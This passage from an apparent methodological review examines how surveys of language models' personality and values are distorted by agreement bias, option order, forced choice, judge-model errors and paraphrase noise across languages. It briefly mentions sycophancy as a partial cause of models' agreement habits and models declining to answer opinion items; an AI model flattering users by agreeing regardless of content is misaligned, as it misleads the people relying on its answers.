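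The estimated bias, b, may include more than agreement. When the scale always runs in the same order, b also includes any preference for the first option or for high numbers. Such a preference cancels out of the estimated trait as long as it affects both wordings equally, but finding out which tendency is causing the bias requires asking each wording in both option orders.

### Bias in tests of personality and risk

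Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The inventory measures five traits, and 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The neuroticism items, for instance, include "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". Each item appeared in a new conversation.

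The main test was the correlation between F and R across respondents. It is negative when respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive when they differ mostly in bias, because F and R then rise together. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. If ρ is the correlation, the share of the systematic variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 9–16% between people and 81–90% between models. Without the five models that gave every item the same number, the correlations among models were still between +0.55 and +0.74, which gives a bias share of roughly 78–87%.

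Bias makes up 81–90% of the differences between models, not of any one answer. If developers had trained every model to have much the same personality, the trait would vary little between models, and bias would make up most of the remaining variation even if the models mostly answered by meaning. A cross-lingual study compares one model's answers in several languages, and the share of bias in those differences could be higher or lower.

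The study also shows that bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Researchers often judge a questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for 29 instruments, including 24 measures of risk preference, some of which were choices between gambles. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, which would normally count as very good, but around zero or below on balanced instruments. Across all 29, instruments with a larger share of reversed items tended to have a lower average correlation between items, and this relationship was stronger for models (−0.95) than for people (−0.41). The pattern persisted when the researchers flipped the response scale for the whole questionnaire.

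More capable models had a weaker bias. Size alone made little difference among the 46 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, but the ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. The proprietary models' typical bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so no single correction would suit all of them, and sycophancy can't be the whole cause.

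### Values and other languages

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference, but they did not test value questionnaires or compare languages. The bias was considerably larger for risk than for personality, so its size differs even between the two subjects they tested. In Kriegmair and Wulff's *Machine individuality* (2026), which covers ratings of words on 14 properties, the share of variation that reflected a model's own view of particular words ranged from 4.8% to 34.0%, depending on the property. The general problem probably extends to value surveys, since many use the same agreement scales, but the 81–90% figure applies only to the personality inventory.

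The closest test on values is *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), which asked eight recent models about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages, using opposite wordings such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?". In all 48 combinations of model and language, the yes-or-no answers leaned towards "no". On average, models expressed a given judgment 22 percentage points less often when the question named that judgment than when it named the opposite. More than half of the variation in this bias was specific to the pairing of model and language, so researchers can't use a model's bias in English to correct its answers in Korean.

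Huang and colleagues also had models choose between two written-out judgments, each labelled with a letter, and presented both orders. The models still favoured the judgment that repeated the question's own term, and reordering can't remove that habit. But content mattered a great deal too. After the researchers subtracted what the models had in common in each language, a model's judgments were closest to its own judgments in another language in 39 of 48 cases, against about 5 expected by chance.

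An earlier study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), also found that the bias depends on language. It turned neutral choices about legal texts into yes-or-no questions for five models in English, German and Polish. In English, the number of answers rejecting the first option rose by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also said "no" more often to "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means agreement, so the bias was towards the word itself. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. The legal questions had correct answers, so the effect on a value score could be quite different.

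In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation share five biases known from human surveys, using questions from American opinion polls. To test the tendency to agree, they rewrote 176 neutral questions as leading ones. A choice between the country being "more united" and "more divided" became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?". They took 50 answers to each version and tested the other four biases the same way. No model matched the human pattern on all five, and every model reacted to spelling mistakes that make no difference to people. Braun objects that a "yes" to "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous, which may have blurred the results on agreement. Even so, there is little reason to correct models' answers using what survey researchers know about human biases.

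### Questionnaires without reversed items

Value questionnaires often lack the reversed questions needed to calculate R. The World Values Survey asks about religion and five other topics on the same importance scale, so a tendency to answer "very important" raises all six scores. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, from the University of Texas at Austin, presents two brief questionnaires in the style of Schwartz's portraits. Respondents rate every portrait from "not at all like me" to "very much like me", and the scoring instructions specify no reverse scoring.

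Users of Schwartz's questionnaires often correct for agreement bias by centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating over all the values from their rating of each one. If a model rates tradition at 5.0 in English with an overall average of 4.5, and at 4.4 in German with an average of 3.9, the centred score is 0.5 in both. Centring removes any bias that is equal for all the values, but it also removes any real difference between the languages that is equal for all of them. The centred score therefore measures only the importance of tradition relative to the other values. A researcher who wants to measure more than relative importance has to write reversed questions.

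### Asking a comparison in both directions

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of opposing statements about seven disputes between the United States and China. In one pair, the first statement is that an official American promise to defend Taiwan would help regional stability more than harm it, and the second is that the promise would harm stability more than help it. Each of the eleven models rated every statement 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", for a total of 19,712 responses.

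The researchers scored every response from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), reversing the sign where agreement favoured China. This puts both versions of a statement on the same scale, so the average of their scores measures the model's opinion, which the researchers call net bias. Half the difference between the scores measures the effect of agreement, which they call swing. A model that answers "agree" to both Taiwan statements scores +1 and −1, for a net bias of 0 and a swing of 1.

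Mistral Small agreed more readily than any other model, yet its net bias was close to zero, at +0.05. Qwen3.6 Plus favored China, with a net bias of −0.73. Guey and colleagues stress that both models had a swing of 0.22, but this figure understates how readily Mistral agreed, since its raw answers averaged +1.22 on the agreement scale. Its swing is probably low because agreeing with the first version is pro-American on four topics and pro-Chinese on three, so most of the swing cancels when the researchers average over topics. The cancellation doesn't affect the net bias, but the size of the agreement habit should be measured on individual questions.

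All eleven models gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. In Portuguese, the control language, the shift from English was only 0.12 points. A stronger habit of agreeing in Mandarin can't easily explain the larger shift, because agreeing with both a statement and its reverse cancels out within each language. However, the method can't distinguish an opinion from a tendency to agree with certain claims for other reasons, because both would produce the same answers.

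Guey and colleagues also tried the method on cultural values, with pairs such as tradition against individual autonomy. Every model leaned towards autonomy, and Mistral's swing reached 1.13. This test was only in English, so it doesn't show whether the models' cultural values change with the prompt language. *Geopolitical Bias Probe*, a public tool based on the same method, lets users enter their own comparison, edit its reversal and choose the languages.

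A net bias of zero can come from balanced views, from agreement with both versions of a question, or from refusals, which Guey and colleagues scored as 0. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite avoided taking a side in 57.7% of its responses.

### When the reversed question goes wrong

Reversing a question can change its meaning. A devout person could sincerely agree with both "Religion is important in life" and its apparent reversal, "A person can live well without religion." The formula would then count part of that person's opinion as bias and move the estimated trait towards the midpoint. Swapping the two sides of a comparison, such as whether tradition matters more than autonomy, is safer because agreeing with both versions is a contradiction. It is still imperfect, since anyone who values the two equally should disagree with both versions.

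Models can also misread reversed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models a Lithuanian workplace survey in which 13 of 68 items were reverse-keyed. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86, while Microsoft-Decision-1, which returns a probability for each point of the scale instead of text, averaged 3.86. Its answers were slightly lower than people's on forward items and far higher on reversed ones. A general tendency to agree would have raised both, so misreading is the better explanation. All the models they tested separated the two kinds of item less sharply than people did.

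If a model misreads reversed items in one language, the correction can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model's true score is 4.2 in two languages and it has no bias, but in the second language it treats a quarter of the reversed items as forward ones. R is then 1.8 in the first language and 2.4 in the second. The estimated trait is 4.2 in the first language but 3.9 in the second, although the forward items correctly showed no difference. Pairs with a settled answer can check for this in each language. For example, Guey and colleagues asked in English whether human activity or natural variability has done more to cause recent warming. A model that rejects the false version can at least follow the reversal.

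The same problem could have inflated Meyer and colleagues' result. A model that reads "I keep my cool" as a sign of neuroticism would have a high R whenever it has a high F, and the test would record a real difference in the trait as bias. When they left out reversed items containing a negation, the correlations changed by only −0.03 to +0.08. This makes misread negations an unlikely cause, but it is weaker evidence about reversed items without negations.

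Negative questions are a particularly bad way to reverse an item in a multilingual survey. When Huang and colleagues asked models questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. For one family of these negative questions, 97% of English replies used "yes" to mean "it was wrong" and "no" to mean "it wasn't", but only 21% of Chinese replies did. Coding every "yes" as a condemnation would therefore make a difference in grammar look like a difference in moral judgment. Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence, or having the model choose between written-out judgments, presented in both orders and under both question wordings.

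Simple coding errors are just as damaging. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescored one of their earlier audits because they had not reversed the models' answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items before comparing them with people's answers. The correction changed the models' ranking.

Finally, the estimate can be wrong if bias does not simply add to opinion. If a model has a true score of 4.8 and a bias of 0.8 on a five-point scale, F is capped at 5 while R is 2.0, so the estimated trait is 4.5. A model may also answer by meaning in some runs and say "agree" in the rest regardless of the question. If its true score is 4 in both languages and it gives this automatic "agree" in 20% of the English runs and 50% of the German ones, the estimates are 3.8 and 3.5. In Huang and colleagues' study, the lean towards "no" was stronger for acceptable acts than for serious violations, so subtracting a constant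 from every answer would not have removed the bias.

A simple precaution is to calculate the language difference twice, once from the forward items and once from the recoded reversed items. Under the additive model, the two estimates have the same sign only if the opinions differ by more than the biases do. In the first example above, the estimates were +0.6 and −0.6, which is reason enough not to report a difference.

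## Choosing between forced choice and free text

Balanced option orders and reversed questions correct for how a model picks from a list, but they don't show whether it would have chosen any of the options if it could answer freely. Suppose a model's natural reply to the religion question is a paragraph saying that religion matters greatly to some people and little to others, and that an AI has no view of its own. Researchers commonly turn such a reply into data in one of six ways.

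| Format | What can distort the answer | What happens to a refusal or a neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | Label bias, and replies that open with a word like "Sure" | It disappears, and the likeliest label counts as the answer |
| Written label | Order and label bias, and the instruction that forces a choice | It becomes an invalid answer, to drop, retry or recode |
| Full text of an option | The length and commonness of the phrase | It disappears if the researcher compares probabilities, and is invalid if the model writes the phrase |
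| Rating | Habits in using numbers | It may become a middle number |
| Reasoning, then an answer | The one line of argument a run happens to follow | A balanced discussion still has to end in a number |
| Open generation, classified afterwards | The kind of text requested, and the classifier's errors | It survives in the text, but the classifier decides what it means |

### The first token and the written answer

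First-token scoring takes little work because there is no text to interpret. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the label it records matches the model's written answer. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 questions from American opinion polls, each with the options in ten different orders. For Llama 2 7B, the first token and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time. The rate was lower for larger versions of Llama 2, at 13.3% for the 70B model.

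Refusals caused much of the disagreement between first-token scoring and written answers. Llama 2 7B declined to answer about half the questions, but first-token scoring still picked an answer to each one, because every label has a probability even if the model goes on to refuse. The model also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so it got none right in its written answers, but first-token scoring still gave it a score.

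Examples in the prompt can distort results more than refusals do. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample question ending in "Answer: C", its first token was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when they only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. In a multilingual study, a sample answer of C in every language could shift all the first-token results toward C and hide a real difference between languages.

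Written answers also changed less with option order in five of the six models. Part of that advantage may come from refusals, since Wang and colleagues counted refusal as an answer, and a model that refuses in every order is perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) nevertheless reached the same conclusion in further tests. The two methods were equally robust only for a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its text.

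Written answers are hard to classify automatically without labelled examples. A program that searched for the option's label or wording classified only 55% of replies correctly, and a Mistral model that had not been trained for the task classified 35% correctly. The same model reached 99% after training on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies, and 96% with only 80. Those replies were in English, so a multilingual study would need labelled examples in each language.

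If researchers compare the probabilities of the full option texts instead, they can correct for length with perplexity, which averages over the n tokens of a phrase:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, and the option with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Shen and colleagues in which this was the most robust way to score ten models on the World Values Survey, although every method showed substantial selection bias. Perplexity scoring still favors common phrases over rare ones, and it cannot record a refusal.

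### What forcing a choice changes

In the best-known test of forced choice, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass, a set of 62 propositions with four answer options and no neutral one. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model choose. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same propositions and options without any such instruction. Four models never gave a valid answer, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers 75.8% of the time.

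They then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but it refused to give any answer in only six. Another 63 contained arguments for both sides, and 22 for one side. Most of the replies that the test would count as missing therefore had content, and often a recognisable position.

Models responded differently to instructions to pick an answer, which ranged from "Only answer with the label" to warnings that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 almost never complied. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but not with those that included threats, while GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6% valid answers under every instruction. A study's choice of instruction can therefore determine which models end up in its results.

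Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write free text about each proposition, such as a blog post, and still told them to take a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and no proposition changed in the other direction.

Such a one-sided result looks like directional response bias, but it's hard to tell which format introduced it. Multiple choice may have inflated agreement, or the writing task may have encouraged disagreement. Of 200 free texts that the researchers labelled by hand, 79% disagreed with the proposition. Testing reversed propositions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The same doubt applies to the finding that both models looked more right-wing and more libertarian in free text. Every change of majority was towards disagreement,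 so the political direction depended on which side the affected propositions favoured.

Forced choice is still reasonable for ranking models on a test like the Political Compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the fixed options because they make large comparisons consistent and manageable, and it limits its conclusions to positions on that test. Those positions give no evidence about what a model would write for a user who asked for help with an essay on taxes.

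### Refusals are not the middle of the scale

A refusal, a neutral opinion and a reply that the software can't read are different outcomes, but some studies record them the same way. Zhong and colleagues, for example, assigned option 3 to any unrecognisable response.

Scoring failed answers as the scale's midpoint can create a false difference between languages. For example, a model's readable answers might average 1.5 on a five-point scale in both English and Arabic, but it gives no readable answer 10% of the time in English and 40% in Arabic. If the researcher scores every failure as 3, the averages become 1.65 and 2.10. Dropping the failures removes this gap, but it can create another if the model refuses different questions in each language, because the two averages then cover different questions. Refusals can also make it impossible to place a model on a cultural map. It is safest to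 compare languages on the questions the model answered in both, and to report refusals and unreadable replies separately for each language.

*STONIC* shows how much of the missing data can come from formatting. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in several formats and treated unreadable answers as missing. Of two instruction-tuned models, Ministral 3 14B always returned a readable rating but never a readable choice between two responses, while Mistral Nemo always returned a readable choice but a readable rating only 4.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 35 configurations lacked the data needed to compare ratings with choices, so filling the gaps with neutral scores would have made about half of them look moderate.

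A habit of giving high ratings can also look like a link between the things rated. *Don't Ask* (2026) found signs of this by comparing eight models' ratings of their own states, such as wellbeing and focus, with probes that estimate the same states from a model's internal activity. In four of six pairs of states, the correlation between the probes did not explain the correlation between the ratings. States are not values, but the result is a reason to be careful when a model's ratings of, say, tradition and religion rise together.

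### Whether free text brings models closer to people

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) reported in *Break the Checkbox* that models match national survey answers better when they aren't forced to choose. They asked five models to answer ten World Values Survey questions and the 24 questions of Hofstede's survey in the persona of a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. Two of the four formats used the survey's scale, in either its ordinary or reversed order. The other two asked for free text, with either an instruction to take a clear stance or the words "Feel free to express yourself". GPT-4o then assigned each free-text answer to a point on the original scale.

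For the World Values Survey, the hard score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer equals the survey's. The soft score also gives credit for near misses:

credit = 1 − |model's answer − survey answer| / (number of options − 1)

Kabir and colleagues mainly count how often each format came first. On Hofstede's survey, the two free-text formats came first in 66.67% of cases, but two of four formats would do so about half the time by chance. With English prompts, the ordinary scale had the best hard score in 33.3% of cases, above the 25% expected by chance. Averaging their World Values Survey scores over the five models, again with English prompts, gives a clearer comparison. Each cell lists the hard score, then the soft score.

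| | Ordinary scale | Reversed scale | Free text, clear stance | Free text, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 44 / 69.2 | 34 / 70.9 | 28 / 60.4 | 32 / 72.4 |
| Bangladesh | 52 / 72.8 | 44 / 72.9 | 46 / 77.6 | 48 / 71.6 |
| United States | 34 / 58.6 | 28 / 55.1 | 38 / 68.8 | 40 / 66.8 |

Free text improved both scores only for the United States. For Germany, it raised the soft score by three points but lowered exact matches from 44% to 32%. With ten questions, a single answer changes a model's hard score by ten points, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

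The scoring might explain the German pattern. If survey answers were spread evenly over a ten-point scale, a model that always answered 5 would be exactly right on 10% of questions but would earn a soft score of 72%, compared with 63% for a model answering at random. Free-text answers are often hedged, and a judge that turns hedged answers into middle numbers would raise the soft score in the same way.

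Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-4o's classifications and put their accuracy at 95.7%. On the World Values Survey, the disagreements were mostly about God, homosexuality and abortion, where people struggled to place a hedged text on the ten-point scale but GPT-4o readily gave it a number. Kabir and colleagues did not test whether these decisions raised the soft scores, so the classifier may have caused part of the gain.

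The wording changed along with the format. On the ordinary scale, the persona rates how important it is to have pleasant colleagues. In the free-text version, the persona gives an opinion on the statement "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance," which is about Germans and already contains an extreme answer. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the framing of a prompt strongly affects how well a model's answers match human ones, so the new wording alone could have changed the scores.

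Some gains are too large to dismiss as partial credit. For the United States, Llama 3.3's hard score rose from 20 on the ordinary scale to 50 in unconstrained text, and its soft score rose from 47 to 76. Free text clearly helped for this model and country, although the experiment can't separate the effect of writing freely from that of the new wording.

Kabir and colleagues also treat unclassifiable answers as evidence about culture. These made up 5.25% of unconstrained answers for Germany and 7% for the United States, but there were none for Bangladesh or, in a follow-up, the Philippines. Many of these answers described faith or abortion as a private matter, which the researchers connect with the secular, individualist values of the two Western countries. This reading is plausible, but a model that reverts to its usual cautious style when playing a Westerner would produce the same pattern,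 and four countries are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

### Reasoning before the answer

Letting a model reason in free text before it chooses an option is a compromise between the two approaches. It also reduced position lock in Won and colleagues' tests. Libovický compared direct answers with reasoned ones, and greedy decoding with sampling, in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and EuroLLM, a model built for European languages. Each model answered 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech, going through the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

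His simplest metric is the mean squared difference. It puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's score and the human average, and averages the result over all the questions. These are the differences from American respondents with English prompts:

| | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
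| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For Mistral with reasoning, the difference from Americans was 0.188 under greedy decoding and 0.022 under sampling. The square roots of these values give typical gaps of about 43% and 15% of the scale. On the same metric, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran, the two most distant countries in the study, differ by 0.069. So, depending on the decoding method, the same model is either about as close to Americans as some Western populations are or further from them than any two of the countries are from each other.

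Greedy decoding produces a single response, which may not be typical of what the model writes. Libovický recommends combining reasoning with sampling, which gave the smallest difference for three of the four models. For the fourth, EuroLLM, reasoning slightly improved the greedy answers but doubled the difference for the sampled ones.

The second metric, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares whole distributions. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers a, it is

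KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when Q gives very little probability to answers that are common in P. It can contradict the first metric. When Llama 3 answered directly, sampling brought its averages closer to the American ones but increased the divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

Both metrics take one question at a time, so neither measures whether the model's answers to different questions are related in the way people's are. Suppose half of a population answers 1 to a question about religion's role in society and 1 to a question about mothers and work, while the other half answers 4 to both. A model answers 1 and 4 in half of its runs, and 4 and 1 in the rest. On each question the model has the same average and distribution as the population, so both metrics are zero, even though nobody in the population gives either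 of the model's combinations of answers.

Libovický's self-correlation distance detects this error. He calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across runs for the model. This gives two tables of correlations, and the distance combines the squared differences between their matching cells into one number. Greedy decoding produces only one run, so the distance can't be calculated for it.

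Reasoning brought Mistral's sampled answers closer to the American averages but raised its self-correlation distance from 1.17 to 1.62. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than Americans' answers were, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80 compared with 1.66.

Using a single conversation may have contributed, because the model's earlier answers were in its context. The metric also treats each run as a separate respondent, which makes more sense when a researcher wants the model to stand in for a population than when they want to know what the model itself favours.

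### One thing with error, or different things

If two formats measure the same value with random error, their results should still correlate. How strongly depends on each format's reliability, expressed as a number from 0 to 1:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two formats each had a reliability of 0.8 and their true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be 0.8. An observed correlation near zero would mean that at least one format is almost pure noise or that the formats measure different things.

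Chetvergov and colleagues ranked Schwartz's ten basic values for each model twice, once from a 40-item questionnaire and once from the model's free-text answers to situations, which a scoring model classified. Across 14 configurations, the median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.037, ranging from −0.18 to 0.46. On average, universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature, ranked second in the questionnaire and ninth in the free text. Conformity rose from ninth to third.

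This number is easy to misuse because the comparison changed the topic, the format and the scoring together, so it can't isolate the effect of format. Didenko and colleagues cite it as a crucial reason for using a single format in their own benchmark, but Chetvergov and colleagues say they expected it, because the questionnaire and the situations share no items. Advice about a divorce, for example, can call for discussing security regardless of how the model rates universalism.

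In their other comparisons, which all used the same situations, models rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote their own. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.44 between ratings and free text. Ratings and choices were more likely to agree because both profiles came from the same ready-made responses with the same value labels. The scoring model did not classify enough texts in any configuration to meet the researchers' own requirement, so they report these correlations only as descriptive results.

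Two results don't depend on a scoring model. In all 17 configurations with enough data, models tended to choose the response they had rated higher, typically about 70% of the time with ties counted as half. Ten configurations passed every statistical check. Models also strongly preferred their own free-text answer to the ready-made ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means choosing their own answer every time in both orders, the median was 0.79. This could reflect a consistent opinion, but it could equally reflect a preference for their own style.

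The formats therefore seem to measure something in common, but too little to justify averaging their results into one profile. Other evidence is also mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Moore and colleagues that found answers fairly consistent between multiple choice and open questions, and a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 took no side. Lee, Yi and colleagues argue in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* that the formats measure different things, with multiple choice testing what a model knows about values rather than what it favours. They compare the distribution of the model's writing with that of human writing.

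Until someone settles this question, claims about a model's values should name the response format. Another researcher can check that a model rates tradition low on a questionnaire, but saying that the model doesn't value tradition assumes that its ratings, choices and essays would all agree.

### Language differences that depend on the format

A forced choice can hide a difference between languages. A model that writes an even-handed essay in English and a firm endorsement in Turkish may still pick "agree" in both languages when it has to choose.

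The format can also reverse the apparent effect of language. These are the average soft scores of Kabir and colleagues' five models playing the man from Berlin:

| | English prompts | German prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale | 69.2 | 63.4 | −5.8 |
| Reversed scale | 70.9 | 70.5 | −0.4 |
| Free text, clear stance | 60.4 | 71.9 | +11.4 |
| Free text, unconstrained | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 |

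With the ordinary scale, German prompts appear to make the models less like Germans. With the reversed scale they appear to have no effect, and with free text they appear to make the models more like Germans. The Bengali results can't show whether this happens in another language, because three of the four Bengali columns in the published table repeat the English results, shifted by one column, for all five models. This apparent copying error also affects the study's overall figures for native-language prompts.

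Decoding can have the same effect. When EuroLLM reasoned before answering, its difference from American respondents was 0.130 in English and 0.358 in Czech under greedy decoding, but 0.125 and 0.120 under sampling. For Qwen's direct answers, the gap appeared only with sampling, at 0.074 in English and 0.041 in Czech, compared with 0.082 and 0.081 under greedy decoding. (Two languages can be equally far from the American answers and still differ from each other.)

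### When the judge reads one language better

Free text avoids the forced choice but adds a judge model, whose accuracy depends heavily on the task. Röttger and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether an English text agreed with a proposition, disagreed or did neither, and it matched the human labels 99% to 100% of the time. In *CCBENCH* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether health advice suited a person's cultural preferences. On 50 responses, it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time.

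Inferring values from free text is even harder. Chetvergov and colleagues applied five scoring methods to the same free-text answers. Universalism ranked first under one method and in the bottom two under another. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since three annotators who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately.

Errors like these become a cross-language shift when the judge makes more of them in one language. Suppose 80% of a model's texts support a statement in both English and Bengali, and the judge mistakes support for opposition, or the reverse, in 2% of the English texts and 20% of the Bengali ones. If p is the true share of support and e the error rate, then

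observed share = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

The observed shares are 78.8% and 68%, so the model seems to support the statement less in Bengali by almost 11 points.

This effect could be present in published results. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) used a judge model to turn text into stances and found that models were less consistent than resampled human answers, particularly outside English. A judge that reads other languages less reliably would add to that inconsistency. Kabir and colleagues found that free text in Bengali and Filipino often correlated negatively with the countries' Hofstede scores. They noticed that the Bengali answers contained little detail or reasoning, which also gives a judge less information, but they reported the judge's accuracy only overall, not for each language.

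A researcher who knows the error rate in each language can correct for it:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the Bengali texts above, this gives (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.80. If the judge misses support more often than opposition, the correction needs a separate error rate for each.

Estimating these rates takes a fair amount of hand labelling. With 50 labelled texts and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 8 points, nearly as large as the false shift in the example. With 200 texts per language, it is about 4 points. An easier first test is to have people carefully translate a set of texts and give the judge both versions. If the judge labels the two versions differently, the model under test can't be the cause.

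## Rewording questions and measuring the noise

A study that asks each question once in English and once in German changes the wording along with the language, because no German sentence matches an English one exactly. The two answers may differ no more than answers to two English wordings of the same question would. To find out, the researcher has to reword the question within each language, repeat the runs, and measure how much the answers vary.

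Suppose, with invented numbers, that five wordings of the religion question give these averages over many runs:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.14 |
| German | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.48 |

On average, the model looks less religious in German by 0.34 of a step. With only one wording per language, a researcher could have reported that it was less religious in German by 0.8 (1.9 against 2.7) or more religious by 0.2 (2.4 against 2.2). Given the scatter within each language, the margin of error on the 0.34 is about 0.29, so the gap is only slightly larger than the margin. That margin couldn't be calculated from one wording per language. Similarly, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a study with a single run per prompt can't compute its own noise floor.

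Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that some shifts in Political Compass results between languages changed size, and a few changed direction, depending on the wording or the questionnaire.

The noise floor is higher for a single question than for an average over many. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares 50 models' answers to questionnaire items that occurred twice. When the prompts were identical, the two answers matched in 70.5% of cases and had a correlation of only 0.55. Each model's average over 35 repeated items was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.915. A difference between languages on one question therefore has to be much larger than a difference in a 35-question average before it can be distinguished from noise.

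### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses 6 to 20 wordings of each World Values Survey question. For example, it rewords "How important is family in your life?" as "How much does family matter in your life?" Models' answers sometimes changed with the capitalization of "God" or the spelling of "organisation", though neither affects a question's meaning. Rewording can also create a mismatch between a question and its answer options. "Very important" doesn't properly answer "How much does family matter?", so whoever checks a paraphrase should read it together with the options.

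Researchers often have a language model write the paraphrases and ask people to check them. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reviewed all their English paraphrases by hand. They removed 3 of 657 on controversial topics and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. In one case, one version asked whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship, and the other asked whether doing so was its "responsibility". For Chinese, German and Japanese, they showed annotators sets of paraphrases and asked, "Are all these questions asking the same thing?" The annotators said yes more often than chance, which is weak evidence that the meanings match closely enough when a few tenths of a step can decide the result. A stricter check would include some paraphrases that deliberately change the meaning and count how many the annotators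 catch in each language.

A paraphrase must also keep the task the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires every version to have the same answer format, scoring and level of reasoning. In a test on MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%.

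The opposite mistake is to write paraphrases that barely differ. Five versions that change only a comma will produce a very low noise floor, and almost any gap between languages will exceed it. The set should also keep the survey's original wording, because that is the version people answered. Didenko and colleagues cite a study whose least stable question became more stable when the researchers returned to the original wording.

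### Two early tests of consistency

Many later studies build on *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on 239 policy statements from seven European countries. The statements came from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Each statement had three paraphrases, a negation containing "not" or a similar word, and an opposite that reversed the meaning without such a word. The researchers put everything into English, used six prompt templates with the two answer labels in both orders, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. To pass the sampling test, a model's share of positive answers had to have a 95% confidence interval that excluded both 0.45 and 0.55, which takes roughly 22 of 30 answers on the same side.

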